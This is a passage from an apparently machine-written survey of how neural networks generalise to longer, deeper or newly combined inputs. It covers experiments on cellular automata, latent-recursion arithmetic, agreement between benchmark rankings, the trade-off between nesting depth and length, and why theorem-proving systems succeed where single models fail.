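| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| Two | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

Interpolation here means predicting an answer from similar examples. If each pattern's answer has weight wₖ, where k is the number of cells that differ, the total weight for 1 minus the total weight against it is 3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃. Closer patterns get at least as much weight, so this difference is never positive. Gray proved similar results for several standard statistical methods, and for every choice of withheld pattern.

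A two-layer transformer could still find the missing value because it predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next. A wrong value at a withheld cell caused errors at later cells where the network received corrections. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With 220 passes on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 did, and average accuracy on the withheld pattern was 71.5%.

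The multi-step training was essential. On a more complex rule with 32 patterns, eight of them withheld, all ten runs with multi-step training succeeded, and average accuracy was 96.7%. When the network predicted only one step, no runs succeeded, and accuracy was 63.1%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The proof about interpolation doesn't cover this second rule, even though success was most reliable there.

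A second experiment used seven operations on whole numbers, such as AND, XOR and shifting binary digits. The network had to work out from example numbers which two operations had been applied, then apply them to another number. It trained on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations. Across four pairs that Gray examined in detail, accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 28.2%, for a right shift followed by XOR, to 73%. It was 55.3% for AND followed by a left shift. Without written intermediate steps, accuracy on the four pairs fell to between 6% and 33%. Nearest-neighbour prediction scored 0%, and the best statistical baseline reached at most 18.2%.

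Gray concludes that transformers are not limited to interpolation. The automaton experiment supports this if interpolation means comparing raw inputs. After training, however, simple methods could often predict the withheld value from the network's internal states, so the result depends on the network having built a more useful representation. The title also overstates the novelty of the rule. The training data never gave the withheld value directly, but two steps of the automaton determined it, so the network inferred the value from its consequences. In the second experiment, each operation appeared in many other training pairs, so success is ordinary recombination with almost complete coverage.

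The automaton also had the same width throughout, and a neighbourhood has only eight patterns, so the experiment has no bearing on larger numbers or deeper expressions. Gray acknowledges that transformers fail at length generalisation and that these results do not show how language models behave after ordinary training.

### Deeper calculations without written steps

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, did test larger and deeper calculations. Each problem is a graph in which some variables have given values and others depend on them. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. For example:

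| Round | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | a = 20, b = 2, c = 6 |
| 2 | d = a + b = 22, e = b + c = 8 |
| 3 | f = d × e = 176, which leaves 15 |

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on graphs of up to 32 variables and tested them on graphs of up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every variable was right. Networks that wrote a chain of thought were nearly perfect up to 32 variables, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 40.

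The alternative, called latent recursion, repeats the same block of layers and keeps its results in the network's internal state instead of writing them out. Each repetition should work out one more round of variables, and deeper graphs get more repetitions. During training, the network receives the correct values after every round. The researchers added two safeguards against accumulating errors. After each repetition, the network converts its internal vectors into definite symbols and numbers, then back into standard vectors. The researchers also corrupted some values during training so that the network learned to correct them in the next round.

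With all of these features, the network was nearly perfect on graphs with up to 128 variables, four times the training limit. Without the conversion to symbols and the error correction, it still did better than a chain of thought, but its accuracy slowly declined as graphs grew. This fits the explanation that small errors build up in the internal vectors.

The designers supplied much of the solution, including the order of calculation, the correct value at each round and more repetitions for deeper expressions. The test kept the same three operations, 23 possible values and 128 variable names. It therefore shows that a network can apply a known procedure to deeper expressions, but it does not test larger constants, new operations or new names.

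## What the cases share and where they differ

The ten bodies of experiment change different features of the input and measure success in different ways.

| Case | What changes | Usual measure | Typical failure | Remedy with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | More digits | Exact match | Combining digits from the wrong columns | Place-value labels, or training on every step with the numbers in external memory |
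| Formal languages | Longer strings | Accuracy per string or token | Transformers lose track of a state, as in parity | A recurrent update that repeats at every symbol |
| Long documents | More tokens | Correct answers | Attention goes to the wrong passages | A program that splits the text into short pieces |
| Step-by-step procedures | More steps | Fully valid solutions | Errors build up along the transcript | Fresh contexts or summaries that keep each stretch short |
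| Graphs | More nodes | Error or accuracy | Wrong values at nodes with unfamiliar neighbourhoods | Operations that match the task, with enough rounds |
| Commands and sentences | New word combinations and structures | Exact match | Outputs stop too early | Pretraining for new word uses, grammatical rules for new structures |
| Chained functions | New orders | Exact match | Wrong answers without intermediate results | Training on every intermediate result |
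| Combined skills | New or larger combinations | Success in one or several attempts | Applying only one of the skills | Rewards on composed problems that the model sometimes solves |
| Images | New attribute pairs, more objects | Accuracy per attribute, object counts | Using one attribute as a clue to another | More combinations in training, local processing for more objects |
| Symbols | Larger constants, deeper expressions, new names | Correct answers | Errors on problems close to solved ones | Renaming in training, repeated layers for deeper expressions |

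The evidence on long documents and combined skills comes mainly from pretrained language models. For formal languages, graphs and chained functions, it comes mainly from small networks trained from scratch. For step-by-step procedures, the best-known failures occurred in large pretrained models, but the remedies worked in small transformers and may not carry over to large pretrained models.

### Do the tests rank models alike?

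If these tests all measured a single ability, a model that beat another on one test should usually beat it on the rest. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this for compositional generalisation. They trained or fine-tuned six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets, made using eight splitting methods. The datasets were SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery (questions about geography) and Spider (questions about many different databases). The table shows exact-match scores for three of the models. Of these, only T5 is pretrained.

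| Test | One-directional LSTM | Transformer | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, held-out patterns | 21.3% | 56.1% | 82.9% |
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 0.4% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| SCAN, length split | 15.3% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| GeoQuery, length split | 18.5% | 22.0% | 41.1% |
| Spider, length split | 12.7% | 17.5% | 35.4% |

They measured agreement between two splits with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models and counts an agreement when the same model scores higher on both splits. τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so nine agreements and six disagreements give (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

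The average τ was 0.22, which is not much better than chance. Rankings from the same split with different seeds agreed at 0.76, so variation between runs cannot account for most of the disagreement. Splits that all tested length agreed even less, at 0.16 on average across the four datasets. A model's rank on one length test therefore only weakly predicts its rank on another.

Splits of the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, agreed much better (0.54) than splits of the two synthetic ones (0.22) or mixed pairs (0.19). Sun, Williams and Hupkes see this as a sign that results on synthetic data may not transfer to realistic data, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. GeoQuery and Spider also both ask a model to turn English questions into formal queries, and the same researchers designed their splits. Eight of the ten synthetic splits come from SCAN, which is a different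 kind of task. The other synthetic dataset, COGS, asks a model to translate English sentences into logical forms. Of the four datasets, it agreed best with the others, so the shared task may matter more than who wrote the sentences.

### Agreement in newer studies

A more recent study, *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), compares length and composition directly in pretrained models. It combined six models with seven prompt styles, giving 42 configurations. The basic task was to pick out time expressions or event mentions from news sentences. The harder versions used whole documents, deliberately altered wording, clinical notes, or a request to extract times and events together.

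For time expressions, configurations that did well on altered wording also tended to do well on longer texts and new subject matter, but their ranking on the combined task was much less closely related to their ranking on altered wording. For events, the rankings on clinical notes were even negatively correlated with the others. The study supports treating composition as partly separate from length. However, "composition" here means doing two familiar tasks at once, not understanding a new arrangement of words. The 42 configurations also use only six models between them, so they are not 42 independent pieces of evidence.

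Strong agreement between tests would not show that they measure the same ability, since some models are better at almost everything. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning tests often matched those on knowledge tests as closely as they matched those on other reasoning tests. The scoring method also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Two tests of length generalisation that both use exact match might therefore agree partly because they are scored the same way.

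Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove the effect of overall performance. They fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured accuracy on the familiar dataset and seven unfamiliar ones at many points in training. They then predicted each unfamiliar score from the familiar one and compared the prediction errors across tests. Suppose the prediction for two tests is 70% and the model scores 74% on both. If the model keeps beating both predictions at the same points in training, the two tests share something beyond overall performance.

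The same two tests could be positively related in one model and negatively related in another, so a relation found in one model may not hold in others. Because these tests all concern one language task and none isolates length, they bear only indirectly on the cases in the table.

Training experiments give a different kind of evidence, because two kinds of generalisation cannot be the same ability if practice improves one and leaves the other unchanged. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly improved performance on harder problems of a familiar type, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practice on an octagon. It helped little with problems that combined skills, and hardly at all with problems that called for a new strategy.

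One problem of this last type asks for the number of n-letter words that can be made from three letters, given n − 1 copies of each. The training problems taught the model to work through cases, but it is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. The three kinds of test use different problems, so some of the difference in results may arise because some problems are harder than others. Park and colleagues avoided this in Countdown by varying puzzle size and expression pattern within one task.

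### When training for depth costs length

A network can even handle great length but fail on nesting depth. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained small networks from scratch to judge whether an arithmetic expression is well formed. The expressions consisted of the symbol id, plus and times signs, and brackets, and those used in training had at most 12 tokens. A two-layer transformer with about 166,000 weights then judged expressions of 1,000 tokens with 100% accuracy, but scored 0% on the five-token expression ((id)).

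The long test expressions were flat, like id + id * id, and so were most of the valid expressions in training. When Wei added more nested expressions to the training data, the transformer could handle brackets nested seven deep. But its accuracy on long flat expressions dropped to 74.5% at 100 tokens, 82% at 500 and 75% at 1,000, where guessing would score 50%. A cellular automaton trained on the same task showed the same trade-off.

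Wei suspects that the training procedure, rather than either architecture, causes the conflict, because two very different designs behaved alike. The experiment covers one small grammar, and Wei did not test whether a larger network or longer training would remove the conflict. Even so, the results show that a single score can mislead, since the original transformer would have seemed perfect if tested only on length and a failure if tested only on depth.

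### Familiar steps

Most of the remedies in the opening table break a large problem into small ones that resemble the training data. This suggests that a network succeeds on a larger problem when every local step looks like one from its training. This explanation fits networks that add with movable pointers, solve subproblems in fresh contexts or update each node of a graph from its neighbours. Bradley provides the most direct measurement. Across several image generators, those that relied more on nearby location marks could draw more objects beyond their training range. In some of them, this reliance and this ability appeared together during training.

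Wei's transformer fits this explanation badly, because it handled 1,000 tokens without local attention. The average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to was 0.28 to 0.38 of the sequence length. Attention to close neighbours would give a figure near 0, and evenly spread attention about 0.33. Most of the attention went to a few positions near the start. Perhaps the information gathered there stays within a familiar range as the expression grows, much as the proportion of each letter does in majority. If so, the steps would still be familiar, though not local.

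Models can also fail when every step is familiar. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, models trained on chains of two operations could not stop after one.

### Covered parts

Another explanation is that networks fail when their training data shows a part in too few contexts. This accounts well for the failures on "jump twice", on functions in unfamiliar places and on colours that appear with too few shapes. It also explains why Wei's transformer failed on brackets until its training data contained more of them.

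Chained lookup tables are the clearest exception. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, transformers trained to output only the final answer failed on every new order of the functions, even though the training data included the functions in many positions and next to many different functions.

Formal languages are another difficulty. Random strings show every letter in every kind of context, yet transformers trained on them do not generalise parity to longer strings. Training on longer strings did not remove the problem in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), which raised the maximum training length from 50 to 200 on 50 more complex languages and tested strings of up to 500 symbols. Success still depended on whether the language had a program in C-RASP, the programming language based on counting. The number of layers also mattered in *Knee-Deep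 in C-RASP* (2025), where transformers usually reached 100% accuracy when they had as many layers as the theory required, even on strings twice as long as those in training.

Neither explanation can replace the other, because the way a network breaks up a problem decided the outcome with lookup tables, while the contents of the training data decided it with arithmetic expressions. Writing out intermediate results turned failure into success on the lookup tables, even though the functions and their orders stayed the same. For arithmetic, extra nested examples in training let the same network handle deeper brackets.

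Both explanations can become circular, because after any failure someone can say that a step must have been unfamiliar or a part poorly covered. Measures calculated before training, such as compound divergence or the shares of functions in each place, avoid this because predictions based on them can turn out to be wrong. Bradley's measure of locality requires a trained network, so it can help explain a result but cannot predict one from the data alone.

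### How new is a new combination?

All these comparisons assume that the test inputs are new. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, offer a way to check how far a study can establish this. They classified 619 experiments from 449 papers by five features: the motivation, the type of generalisation, the kind of change in the data, the source of that change and the stage at which it occurs. Besides composition and structure, the types of generalisation include transfer to new tasks, languages and subject areas, and robustness to small changes, so a model could pass every test of length and composition and still fail on clinical notes or in another language.

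The stage matters most for judging novelty.

| Where the data change | Example | What the researcher knows |
|---|---|---|
| Between training and test | A small network trained on SCAN | All the training data |
| Between fine-tuning and test | Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on SCAN | The fine-tuning data, but usually not the pretraining data |
| Between pretraining and test | A reasoning model given the Tower of Hanoi | Usually very little |

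The taxonomy has a separate label, "assumed", for changes that researchers suppose but have not established. Many tests of commercial models belong there.

One way to look for hidden exposure is to replace real words with invented ones. When Sun, Williams and Hupkes did this on SCAN, COGS and GeoQuery, accuracy fell sharply for the pretrained models but not for those trained from scratch. The pretrained models' original scores had therefore depended on knowledge of the words. They may still not have seen the test combinations, because invented words also lack meanings that a model could use and split into unusual tokens.

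Searching the pretraining data would be more direct, but it is hard even when the data are public. Boglioni and colleagues found it too demanding for OLMo2, a model family with open training data. They also tried two methods of detecting test examples in pretraining data, with mostly inconclusive results.

Even a correct answer to a truly new input doesn't show how the network found it. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, fine-tuned T5 to translate sentences into logical forms and withheld passive sentences with relative clauses, all of which the model then translated correctly. Cao and Wang could read from the model's internal states who did what to whom, and changing that information changed the output, so the model used it.

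Being able to read information out of a network is not enough to show that the network uses it. In 34 control cases, Cao and Wang knew that the network did not use the signal they were examining. Treating every readable signal as one the network used would have given the wrong verdict in 13 of these cases, while their full set of checks was wrong in one. The formulas that recover module strengths from a network's hidden units are weaker evidence because they show only that the strengths can be read out.

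### Major theorems and simple failures

In 2026, AI systems that used search, tools and proof checkers proved major theorems. This may seem inconsistent with the failure of some models to list the moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks.

The cases differ largely in what the network has to do alone. In a typical generalisation test, one network gets one attempt without tools, and any mistake counts as failure. A theorem-proving system can divide a problem into parts, leave calculations to ordinary programs, try many approaches and reject the ones that fail a check.

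Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a network gets each right 99.9% of the time, independently. It would write the whole proof without error about once in 22,000 attempts. If a proof checker catches each wrong step immediately and the network tries again, it needs only about ten extra steps on average. Search also helps. If one approach in a thousand works, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a successful one, and the checker can identify it.

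Neither method helps if the network never produces the right step. For example, an answer-only transformer that cannot apply functions in a new order would still fail with more attempts. A new theorem is therefore evidence that the networks involved can sometimes propose correct steps on unfamiliar problems. It does not show that any of them could reliably carry out a long procedure without checks, or how close the parts of the proof were to the training data.
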